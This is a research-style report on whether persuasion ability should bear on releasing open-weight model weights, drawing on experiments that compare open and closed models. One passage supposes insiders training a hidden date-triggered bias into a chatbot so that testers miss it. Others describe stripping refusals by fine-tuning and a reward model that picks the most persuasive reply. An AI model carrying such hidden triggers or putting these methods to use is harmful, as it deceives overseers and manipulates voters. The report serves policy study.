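# Should a Model's Power to Persuade Voters Affect Whether Its Weights Are Released?

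## What an open-weight release is, and how election persuasion is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A closed model stays on computers controlled by its developer or a partner, and the public uses it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Companies release large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in both ways. Researchers have found in controlled experiments that talking with such a chatbot can change people's political opinions. This raises the question of whether a model's power to persuade voters should affect a developer's decision to release it. The question matters more for open models because a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model after launch but cannot recall published weights.

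### Weights and what a download allows

A language model produces text by putting the user's words through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The model's grammar, knowledge and ability to argue about tax policy all depend on their final values. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), and the biggest have more. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, and the software developer Willison (2026) gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes.

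Developers train a model in stages. A long first run on huge text collections gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training is the training after that run, and it shapes how the model holds a conversation, what tone it takes, and which requests it refuses. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. The developer can do it, and so can anyone else who has the weights.

A person who downloads a model can therefore do several things that a customer of a closed service cannot. They can run it privately on their own machine with no company keeping a log, fine-tune it for their own purposes, and keep their copy unchanged for as long as they like, whatever the developer later does to its own service. They can also remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that the filters developers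 place around a model to block harmful requests are trivial to switch off once the user runs the model, and that fine-tuning can undo the refusals trained into the model itself.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried to make both open and closed models more persuasive. They could fine-tune the open models on thousands of successful persuasive dialogues, but they had to use the closed ones largely as supplied. Their second method, a persuasion reward model, needed no access to weights. It scores a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn and picks the one it predicts will change the listener's mind most. This worked with closed models too, so someone who wants a more persuasive chatbot does not always need an open one. However, the developer of a closed model can still notice such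 a customer and cut them off.

Hardware only loosely limits who can run a model with published weights. Willison describes 27 billion parameters (another word for weights) as an excellent size for a reasonably specified laptop, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is a capable model of that size. Kimi K3 is far too big for a laptop, but on the day Moonshot published its weights, Willison found seven providers renting access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. A hosting company can keep logs and refuse customers, but the original developer does not control how it does so.

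An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open-source" one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Most prominent models don't meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The weights also come with a licence. Some licences allow nearly anything, while others forbid certain uses or require large businesses to sign a separate agreement. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but it doesn't prevent an anonymous user from running the model.

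Developers have ordinary reasons to publish a model's weights. Businesses want models they can run on their own servers with their own data, and researchers can study an open model in ways a closed service doesn't allow. Developers also have a commercial motive. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond the company's own machines.

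### Why nobody can undo a release

Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. A few months later, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its download page and published a corrected model, but every existing copy would have kept working, and its owners could have kept sharing it.

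A developer therefore has to choose before publication whether to release the weights, delay them, release a weaker version or keep the model closed. Even a short delay can be useful, because it gives time to watch how people use the model while the developer can still intervene. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers of its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, twelve days later. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*).

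As of late 2026, Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December, 93 days behind a publicly available closed model that reached the same score on a general index of ability. The leading American model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December and which Raschka places 177 days behind. Alibaba (with its Qwen models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Tencent (Hy) all published large models during the year, and Amazon's own comparisons include Mistral Large 4, from France, and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. Chinese models also made up 41% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes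 global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), though neither download figures nor these ability rankings measure persuasion.

### Persuasion, manipulation, falsehood and fake recordings

Public worry about AI and elections mixes together at least four things. Suppose a chatbot is used to win votes for a candidate who promises to reopen a local hospital. It persuades with reasons if it sets out waiting times, costs and the candidate's record, and leaves the voter to weigh them. It manipulates if it bypasses the voter's judgement, for example by posing as a frightened neighbour or exploiting loneliness the voter has confided. It spreads a falsehood if it gives a wrong waiting time, whether or not this changes anyone's mind. A fabricated recording of the rival candidate mocking patients is a different kind of deception, because it fakes evidence that an event took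 place.

These can overlap, and people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. For example, campaigns have always produced true but one-sided lists of facts, and it is debatable whether such a list is an honest argument. Some developers and regulators use the term "harmful manipulation" for changing beliefs or behaviour at scale in ways that cause serious harm, but each defines it differently. The distinction matters for interpreting the experiments because a five-point change in a rating looks the same whether good reasons or a trick caused it.

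Falsehood is easier to measure separately, because researchers can check claims without measuring any change in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a quantity they call information density, and had a model with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample, and their scores agreed closely with the model's. In one condition, described in the 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the researchers told a model to make information up. It produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. Persuasive power and inaccuracy are thus separate properties of a model, and a case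 against releasing it could rest on either.

The rest of this report covers persuasion by text and conversation. Fake images and voices raise separate problems, such as how to prove where a recording came from, and tests of how well a chatbot argues are not relevant to them.

### How a persuasion experiment works

The *Science* study shows the usual design. The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read statements of a political opinion and rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned people at random, some to a chatbot with instructions to win them over to a particular position and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive exchanges ran from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated their agreement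 again. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

persuasive effect = average final rating in the conversation group − average final rating in the control group

The result is in percentage points on the 0 to 100 scale. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, so any gap between them at the end must come from the conversation or from chance. Comparing against the control group also removes changes that would have happened anyway, because people change their answers a little when they see a question twice, and news may break in between. The formula doesn't include the first rating, but collecting it makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers look separately at people who began as opponents.

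The measured effect can depend on what the control group does, which issues are chosen, and who leaves early. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had its control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so that any effect of simply talking to a chatbot cancels out. Neither kind of control deals fully with participants who guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. The choice of issue matters because somebody who already rates a policy at 95 can move up by only five points, so for part of the *Science* study the researchers chose issues with moderate initial support. If people whom the chatbot annoyed quit before the final rating, the effect would look too large. Between about 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after assignment, at slightly different rates across conditions, but the main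 results held when the researchers reran the analysis as though those people had kept their original opinions.

### From a shift in opinion to a change of vote

The following numbers are invented. Ten voters rate their preference between two candidates from 0 (certain to vote for Brown) to 100 (certain to vote for Adams), and anyone above 50 votes for Adams. Five go into a control group and five talk to a chatbot that favours Adams. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two groups start with identical ratings. The last two columns show two possible outcomes of the conversations.

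| Rating before (both groups) | Control group, after | Chatbot group, after: outcome 1 | Chatbot group, after: outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 32 | 25 |
| 35 | 36 | 45 | 41 |
| 45 | 45 | 49 | 53 |
| 60 | 61 | 68 | 72 |
| 90 | 92 | 91 | 94 |
| **Average: 50** | **51** | **57** | **57** |
| **Votes for Adams: 2** | **2** | **2** | **3** |

The chatbot group rises by seven points in both outcomes, but the control group rises by one without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is 57 − 51 = 6 points. In outcome 1 that effect changes no votes at all. The three Brown supporters have all warmed to Adams and would all still vote for Brown. In outcome 2 the same six points include one voter who crosses the middle, and Adams gains one vote in five. The average cannot tell these two apart. What matters for the count is how many people start near the line and whether the conversation moves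 those people or others. (With five voters to a group, a difference of this size could easily be luck, which is why real studies use thousands.)

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises an experiment in *Nature* that assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot favouring either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points along a scale towards Harris, which does not mean that 3.9% of them switched sides. Some studies also report how many people switched sides. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 48% of the people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, while the average shift in their first experiment was about 13 points. Both figures describe the same kind of conversation, but the 48% can include people who moved from just below the midpoint of the scale to just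 above it. Both are based on policy ratings given minutes after the chat ended, not on votes.

### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or holds back a release. For persuasion, the threshold might be an average shift of a given number of points in an experiment like those above. The weights of any model that exceeded it would stay private.

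Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Petropoulos and colleagues report that OpenAI considered this risk for gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that the result was no more dangerous than other models already available, and released gpt-oss.

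## Three views on whether persuasion should count in the decision

A high persuasion score could have held up the release of gpt-oss under the earlier safety rules in OpenAI (2023), but not under the main safety rules OpenAI had when it tested the model in the summer of 2025. People outside the company disagree about whether persuasion should count, and they hold roughly three views. Some would let persuasive ability above a set level stop or delay the release of weights (the threshold view). Some would have developers measure the ability and publish the result without basing the release decision on it (the disclosure view). Others would leave persuasion out of the decision and deal with it through usage rules, platforms and election law (the downstream view).

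Few people have written about exactly this question. Most writers discuss open models in general or persuasion by any model, so a full case for each view has to combine reasons from several writers.

### The threshold view: persuasion can hold back the weights

1. A model above some level of persuasive ability could change enough votes to alter an election result.
2. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the model's refusals, train it further to persuade, and run it where no company can watch.
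3. If harm follows, nobody can recall the copies, and a country can seldom rerun the election.
4. Waiting costs less than a mistake, because a developer can always publish later but can never unpublish.
5. A model above that level should therefore stay closed, at least until its developer has safeguards that survive publication.

*How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) gives the fullest account of why publication is different. Harris, a former Meta employee, calls the decision to publish "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". Besides the loss of monitoring, Harris notes that a closed service can cap how much text each customer generates, while only hardware limits someone who runs the model privately. One example of harmful fine-tuning is GPT-4chan, an open model trained by its creator to imitate a forum notorious for hate speech. People downloaded it more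 than 1,500 times before Hugging Face took it down, and copies stayed available elsewhere.

Harris rejects the objection that serious propagandists will get hold of a model anyway. A few wealthy states can train their own, Harris argues, but hundreds or even thousands of other organised groups cannot, because a highly capable model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Published weights give those groups a model they could not have built. Harris wrote this in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 was the most famous open model. The argument is weaker if such groups can already choose among many strong open models.

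The first premise, that persuasion could alter a result, rests partly on forecasts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that adapt and imitate human social behaviour, and warns of manipulation "on a population-wide level". It adds that the eventual impact is not predetermined. King's College London suggests that professional influence operations may well choose open-weight models, which they can run on a local computer. But it reports that the design of the fake persona appears to matter more than the choice of model. If so, a rule based on each model's persuasion score would miss much of the problem. Harris's own example of an election that AI may have influenced, in Slovakia, involved a fake audio recording, which no test of a chatbot's arguments would have caught.

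Nobody named here holds the whole position in the numbered argument. Harris wants a pause on all new open releases, followed by licensing, but the proposed triggers are measures such as computing power, training cost and general test scores. OpenAI's 2023 rules did include a limit on persuasion, but it applied to all the company's models, open or closed. OpenAI would deploy only models it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and a "high" rating meant an ability that could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". Petropoulos and colleagues want shared thresholds for open releases, with stricter conditions for more capable models, but the misuse they discuss is mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons.

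Delaying release is the milder version of this view. It works better for election risks than for weapons risks because an election has a date, so a developer could hold the weights until after polling day. But that would protect only one election, and when a model is used worldwide, another election is always approaching somewhere. Under Harris's pause, governments would give social networks, messaging services and other channels a binding deadline to prepare for AI-written content, and releases could resume once developers had met their own requirements, rather than after an election.

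The claim that waiting does less harm than a mistake is also open to dispute. Petropoulos and colleagues note that open models give startups, teachers and governments tools they could not otherwise use. A long delay certainly gives up some of that benefit to avoid a harm that may not happen.

### The disclosure view: measure persuasion, but do not let it decide

1. A developer can measure how far a model moves people's opinions before releasing it, and outsiders can repeat the test.
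2. Platforms, election officials and researchers can prepare better if they know the result.
3. The same result can come from good reasons or from tricks, and an effect in one setting is a poor guide to the effect in another.
4. Nobody can therefore say yet which score makes a model too dangerous to publish.
5. Developers should publish the measurement before release and make the decision on other grounds.

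Much of the support for this comes from Google DeepMind's research. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told AI models to manipulate participants, then measured changes in the participants' beliefs and behaviour. Some participants made simulated investments, and others chose between dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area generally did not predict success in another. If so, a model's score on investments is weak evidence of how it would affect votes. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind published the study materials so that others can run the same tests.

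King separates how well a model manipulates people from how often it tries to. Both matter for a closed model, but how well it manipulates matters much more for an open one, because anyone who downloads the weights can tell the model to manipulate people. The studies found the most manipulative behaviour when researchers gave that instruction.

A high persuasion score may also reflect a benefit, such as an ability to correct false beliefs. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the persuasiveness of language models "important, but not inherently good or bad", and cites a study in which tailored models slightly reduced conspiracy beliefs by giving people specific facts that contradicted false claims about a stolen election. A rule based only on how much a model changes people's beliefs would count that result against the model.

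The case for publishing results anyway is that outsiders have nothing to compare without them. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable safety evaluations. Their complaint is about dangerous capabilities in general, but it also applies to persuasion.

In practice, Google DeepMind's own position is somewhere between the threshold view and the disclosure view. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company reviews a detailed safety argument before it launches a model that reaches such a threshold. But the company calls the manipulation threshold exploratory, expects that it may change substantially, and allows itself to publish weights if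 it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Supporters of a threshold have a good objection to publishing a measurement now and working out later what it means. That is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can still act on what researchers learn. But if researchers establish a year after an open model's release that its score was dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A dishonest campaign could also use a public ranking of persuasive models to choose which one to download.

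### The downstream view: leave persuasion out of the decision

1. A model persuades with the same abilities that make it useful, such as knowing facts, explaining them and answering objections, so a developer cannot withhold one and publish the other.
2. Persuading voters is ordinary political speech. The harm comes from what some people do with it, such as lying or posing as someone else.
3. Those acts take place in campaigns and on platforms, where rules can reach them whichever model the person used.
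4. Withholding weights leaves persuasive power with the few companies that run the best closed models.
5. Persuasion should therefore not count in release decisions, and usage rules, platforms and election law should deal with its misuse.

OpenAI now comes closest to this view, though it does not rely on all of these reasons. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It also states that persuasion does not meet the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*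 (2026) adds that measures such as monitoring after launch may deal with manipulation better than tests before launch. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that AI's persuasive abilities in politics were "still a contested issue".

These remedies work much better for closed models than for open ones. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids customers from producing campaign messages at scale, and the company can restrict the accounts of those who do. People who run a downloaded model have no account to restrict, and the developer can't monitor their use. OpenAI's reasons for leaving persuasion out of the decision are therefore stronger for its own chatbot than for the release of weights.

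For open models, that leaves the platforms and the law. The blog Educated Guesswork argues that sophisticated users already have open models powerful enough for many purposes, so policy has to concentrate on the effects of misuse. But it concedes that much malicious AI-written content can't be reliably detected and that its spread is hard to stop. Harris agrees about detection but concludes that releases should wait until the platforms are ready. Since Harris wants rules for platforms too, much of the disagreement between the threshold view and the downstream view is about whether platforms must be ready before a model is released.

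Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives a reason to think the downstream measures could be enough. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. In the experiments, researchers pay people to talk to the chatbot, but a campaign has to find its own audience, usually on a platform that somebody else runs.

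The claim that persuasion is inseparable from usefulness has mixed support. The psychologist David Rand, a senior author on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that models became more persuasive as they made more factual claims. Citing evidence is a general skill, so this finding supports the claim. But model size made only a slight difference, and the largest gains came from how researchers trained and instructed the model. A developer could therefore publish a generally useful model and keep back any version trained specially to persuade, but it could not stop a buyer from doing that training or from telling the model to use many facts.

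### The free-speech argument

Democracies let candidates, newspapers, unions and neighbours try to change how people vote, and they do not restrict a speaker for being good at it. Under a persuasion threshold, however, the better a model argues, the closer it comes to being restricted. The threshold could also keep the model from voters who want to hear the best case for a policy and from small campaigns that cannot afford skilled writers.

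The argument relies on the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Simon also draws this distinction, though not to defend free speech. If chatbots win voters over with reasons that those voters can inspect and reject, the experiments are fairly good news. Ethan Porter, who co-directs an institute on data and democracy at George Washington University, told Scientific American that the experiments show how facts and evidence "can form the bedrock of successful persuasion".

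A developer that keeps its weights private has not silenced anyone, though. Campaigns can still write their own arguments or use another model. The US First Amendment restricts government, not a company's choices about its own products. The argument is stronger against a law that banned publishing models above a certain persuasion score, since officials would then be restricting a tool for political argument because of its effect on opinion.

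The free-speech argument also covers only part of what people could do with a downloaded model. A voter cannot properly weigh a reason that depends on an invented statistic, or judge the sincerity of software posing as a worried neighbour. The philosopher Adina Roskies warned in the same article that people are swayed by "apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". Supporters of the argument can accept this and call for laws against fraud and impersonation, which target deception rather than persuasive skill. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce such laws against an anonymous person with a downloaded model.

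### Who holds the power if the weights stay private

Open-source advocates say that sharing models distributes power and encourages competition (Tech Brew, 2024). The corresponding worry about elections is that if only closed models persuade well, their owners will decide who may use that ability and for what. Even Harris writes that no single entity should be able to act as gatekeeper to AI.

Closed models already persuade well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, seven closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. It also warns that, as people come to rely on AI for advice about elections, malicious actors who gained control of these systems could use them for mass persuasion.

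Those actors could be insiders. Suppose an executive at a company with a popular chatbot favours one candidate, or a party privately promises the company a large contract. Outside testers examine the model before launch and find it even-handed. A month before the vote, somebody at the company edits the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, so that the chatbot describes one candidate's record more kindly to users in a few close districts. Engineers could instead train in a bias that appears only in response to a trigger, such as the date, and testers who did not know the trigger would probably miss it. Each voter sees only their own conversation and may well take any error they notice for an ordinary mistake. The company holds most of the records that would reveal the pattern.

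This scenario is hypothetical, but outsiders would find it hard to rule out. Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, asked in Scientific American how anyone could guard against, or even detect, a model designed around an anti-democratic ideology.

Publishing a model's weights would help researchers study it. They could examine its internal workings and, because a downloaded copy does not change, ask it the same questions in spring and on the eve of the vote. But published weights can still contain a hidden trigger, and a company that hosts an open model can add secret instructions. Publishing one model also does not correct the bias in a different model that most voters use.

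Governments could also build models themselves. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) describes a movement for "Public AI", in which civic technologists in the governments of Singapore, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland are developing alternatives to the large companies' models. This shifts some of the companies' power to governments, but government leaders also want to win elections.

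The insider argument works only if chatbots can influence elections, which many supporters of the downstream view doubt. The two positions are compatible if influence depends on getting voters' attention. A propagandist with a downloaded model has to find people willing to talk to it, whereas voters already bring their questions to a popular chatbot. On that reasoning, the closed model could be more dangerous than the downloaded one, even if both argue equally well.

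### The questions that divide the views

Six questions of fact and method separate these positions.

- **Do open models persuade as well as closed ones?** If they are much weaker, publishing them gives away less than supporters of a threshold fear, but the worry about a few companies holding the power grows.
- **Are open models less accurate when they persuade?** The free-speech argument assumes that voters receive reasons worth weighing.
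- **Do the effects measured in experiments carry over to elections?** Both the threshold view and the insider argument need the answer to be yes, at least in close races.
- **What does one more release add?** Harris's case depends on published weights giving groups something they could not otherwise get.
- **Can anyone draw a defensible line?** The threshold view requires a test that distinguishes dangerous models from merely articulate ones, and a score at which to act. Supporters of disclosure think neither exists yet.
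- **Do any safeguards hold once the weights are public?** If some do, a developer could publish a persuasive model with those protections in place. If none do, usage rules cannot restrain a person who runs the model privately, and platforms and the law have to do the work.

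## Whether open models persuade as well as closed ones

In the *Science* study, the best open models were about as persuasive as a typical closed model and roughly three points behind the best one. The gap matters to both sides of the release debate because a small one means developers give away a lot of persuasive power when they publish weights, while a large one means a few companies keep that power. However, the newest models in the study date from spring 2025. Two experiments from early 2026 included newer open models and found no consistent gap, but one measured which books people chose, and the other used AI models as voters.

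### Open and closed models in the *Science* study

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They had 19 models argue for positions on 707 issues in British politics, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Their main comparison covered 17 models with no special training in persuasion. Twelve were open models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, nine from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family and three from Meta's Llama 3 family. The five closed models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5 and two versions of GPT-4o, all from OpenAI, and Grok-3 from xAI.

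The table gives the persuasive effect of 11 of these models in points on the 0 to 100 scale. A dash means the researchers did not use the model in that experiment.

| Model | Weights | Who did the post-training | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Open | The researchers | 1.2 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | The researchers | 5.2 | 5.9 | – |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Open | The researchers | 6.3 | – | – |
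| Qwen1.5-110B-chat | Open | Alibaba | 7.7 | – | – |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | Open | Alibaba | 8.7 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Open | The researchers | 8.7 | 7.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | OpenAI | – | 8.4 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Closed | OpenAI | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Grok-3 | Closed | xAI | – | – | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | OpenAI | – | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Closed | OpenAI | – | – | 11.8 |

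The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is a useful baseline because all three experiments included it and its effect barely changed, even though the first experiment covered ten issues and the later ones covered hundreds. Two open models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen1.5-72B-chat, were about as persuasive. Each moved opinion by 8.7 points in the first experiment, and the margins of error (between half a point and a little over one point) are too wide to rank the three models. GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were clearly more persuasive than every open model, but Grok-3, probably the largest model in the study, was barely ahead of the best open ones. The closed models therefore differed from each other by about as much as the best closed model differed from the best open one.

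The comparison is also a little unfair to the open models. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave ten of the 12 open models the same generic post-training, using 100,000 conversations from the public dataset UltraChat. People who download a model usually run the version its developer trained for chat, which is often much better at conversation. The study tested Qwen1.5-72B in both forms. It moved opinion by 6.3 points with the researchers' training and by 8.7 with Alibaba's, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Alibaba's version was also as persuasive as GPT-4o, although its first training run used perhaps a thirtieth of the computing power, going by outside estimates for GPT-4o.

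### How much size matters

Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the number of arithmetic operations in a model's first training run, which they call effective compute. Across all the models, ten times as much compute went with about 1.6 more points of persuasion (the plausible range was 1.1 to 2.1). As a formula:

expected gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(compute of the larger model ÷ compute of the smaller model)

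Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, so a hundredfold increase adds about 3.2 points. Among the ten models with identical post-training, each tenfold increase added slightly more, 1.83 points. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, used about 51 times as much compute as Llama-3.1-8B. The logarithm of 51 is about 1.7, so the predicted gap at the higher rate is 1.83 × 1.7, or 3.1 points. The measured gap was 3.5 points in the first experiment and 1.7 points in the second.

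Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion, so open models may not lag in persuasion just because their developers had less computing power. The estimate was a gain of 0.3 points per tenfold increase, with a range from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9. The clearest example is two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed were the same size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison, which is more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

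Companies treat their post-training methods as trade secrets, so the researchers could not say what OpenAI had changed. They did find that the newer version made far more checkable claims, averaging 9.4 per conversation with ordinary instructions, compared with 2.9 for the older one.

A developer of open models with modest computing resources could therefore catch up in persuasion through better post-training, without building a bigger model. A developer could also publish a model much more persuasive than its last one without intending to, since a routine update to a general-purpose chatbot can apparently add several points. It would not know this from the model's size or training cost, which are among the measures Harris proposed as triggers for regulation.

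### How a persuasion reward model picks each reply

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful method for open models was a persuasion reward model.

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade somebody, along with that person's opinion before and after.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations. Given a conversation up to some point, this copy learned to predict how far the person's opinion would end up moving. This copy is the reward model.
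3. In a new conversation, the persuading model writes 12 different replies to the person's latest message (20 in the third experiment).
4. The reward model reads the conversation so far with each candidate reply attached, and gives each one a score.
5. The system sends the reply with the highest score and discards the rest. When the person answers, it repeats the process from step 3.

In an invented example, a voter writes that the town cannot afford to reopen its hospital. The persuading model drafts three replies: a question about what the voter would cut instead, a story about a patient, and a comparison of the cost of reopening with the cost of sending patients elsewhere. If the reward model predicts that these would shift the voter's view by 1, 2 and 4 points, the voter sees only the third. Choosing a reply this way does not change the persuading model's weights.

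The next table gives the persuasive effect of several models with and without this step. For closed models that the researchers tested in both later experiments, the figures come from the third experiment.

| Model | Weights | Without the reward model | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Open | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 8.4 | 8.1 |
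| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Closed | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | Closed | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Closed | 11.8 | 12.7 |

In a preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, with the reward model, was at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is the most striking result, because a model with 8 billion parameters can run on a laptop. They conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on closed models. They also think their method understates what is possible, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions. The replies would vary more if they also used different styles of argument.

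There are three reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, so the system was only partly open and OpenAI could have refused to host the reward model. Somebody who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to train an open model to do the scoring, and the study did not test how well that works. They would also have to collect their own training conversations, because the researchers have kept the raw transcripts private to protect participants. Collecting tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion is expensive. A government or a large campaign could afford it, but a lone propagandist probably could not.

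Second, the reward model may have helped the Llama models because their training was crude, rather than because they were open. On average it added 2.3 points to the two open models but only 0.6 to the closed ones, and in the second experiment it had no measurable effect on the closed ones. The researchers suggest that a polished model gives similar answers each time, so the reward model has little to choose between. If that is right, a reward model would probably add less to a polished open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro than it did to Llama-3.1-8B. Kimi would already be more persuasive without one, though, so it might not need it.

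Third, the method that requires access to weights was the one that failed. The researchers fine-tuned both Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and combining it with the reward model added nothing significant either. Other kinds of retraining might still make a downloaded model more persuasive. Imitating good conversations is one of the simpler forms of training, and a more ambitious operator could train a model directly to earn high scores from the reward model, which the researchers did not try.

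Even with these methods, the open models were less persuasive than the best closed one. The best open combination in the study, Llama-3.1-405B with both fine-tuning and the reward model, reached 9.9 points, compared with 12.7 for the best closed one in the table.

### Instructions, personal data and conversation

Some ways of making a model more persuasive require neither access to its weights nor further training, so users of both open and closed models can use them. The most effective was telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. When the researchers randomly gave models one of eight sets of instructions, this one produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to argue in the style of parliamentary debate also helped, by about 1.3 points. Storytelling made no difference on average. Models became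 slightly less persuasive when told to appeal to the listener's moral values or to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing.

This instruction widened the gap between the closed models. It raised GPT-4.5 from 10.5 to 15.5 points and the March 2025 GPT-4o from 11.8 to 15.4, but raised the August 2024 GPT-4o only from 8.5 to 10.4. A comparison under ordinary instructions may understate how much two models differ when someone is really trying to persuade. If today's open models respond to the instruction as the stronger closed models did, their scores under ordinary instructions will make them seem less persuasive than they can be.

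Personal data made much less difference than public discussion of "microtargeting" suggests. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender, party and other details. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. A campaign might prefer a downloaded model because it could use a private voter file without showing it to an AI company, but in these experiments such data added very little.

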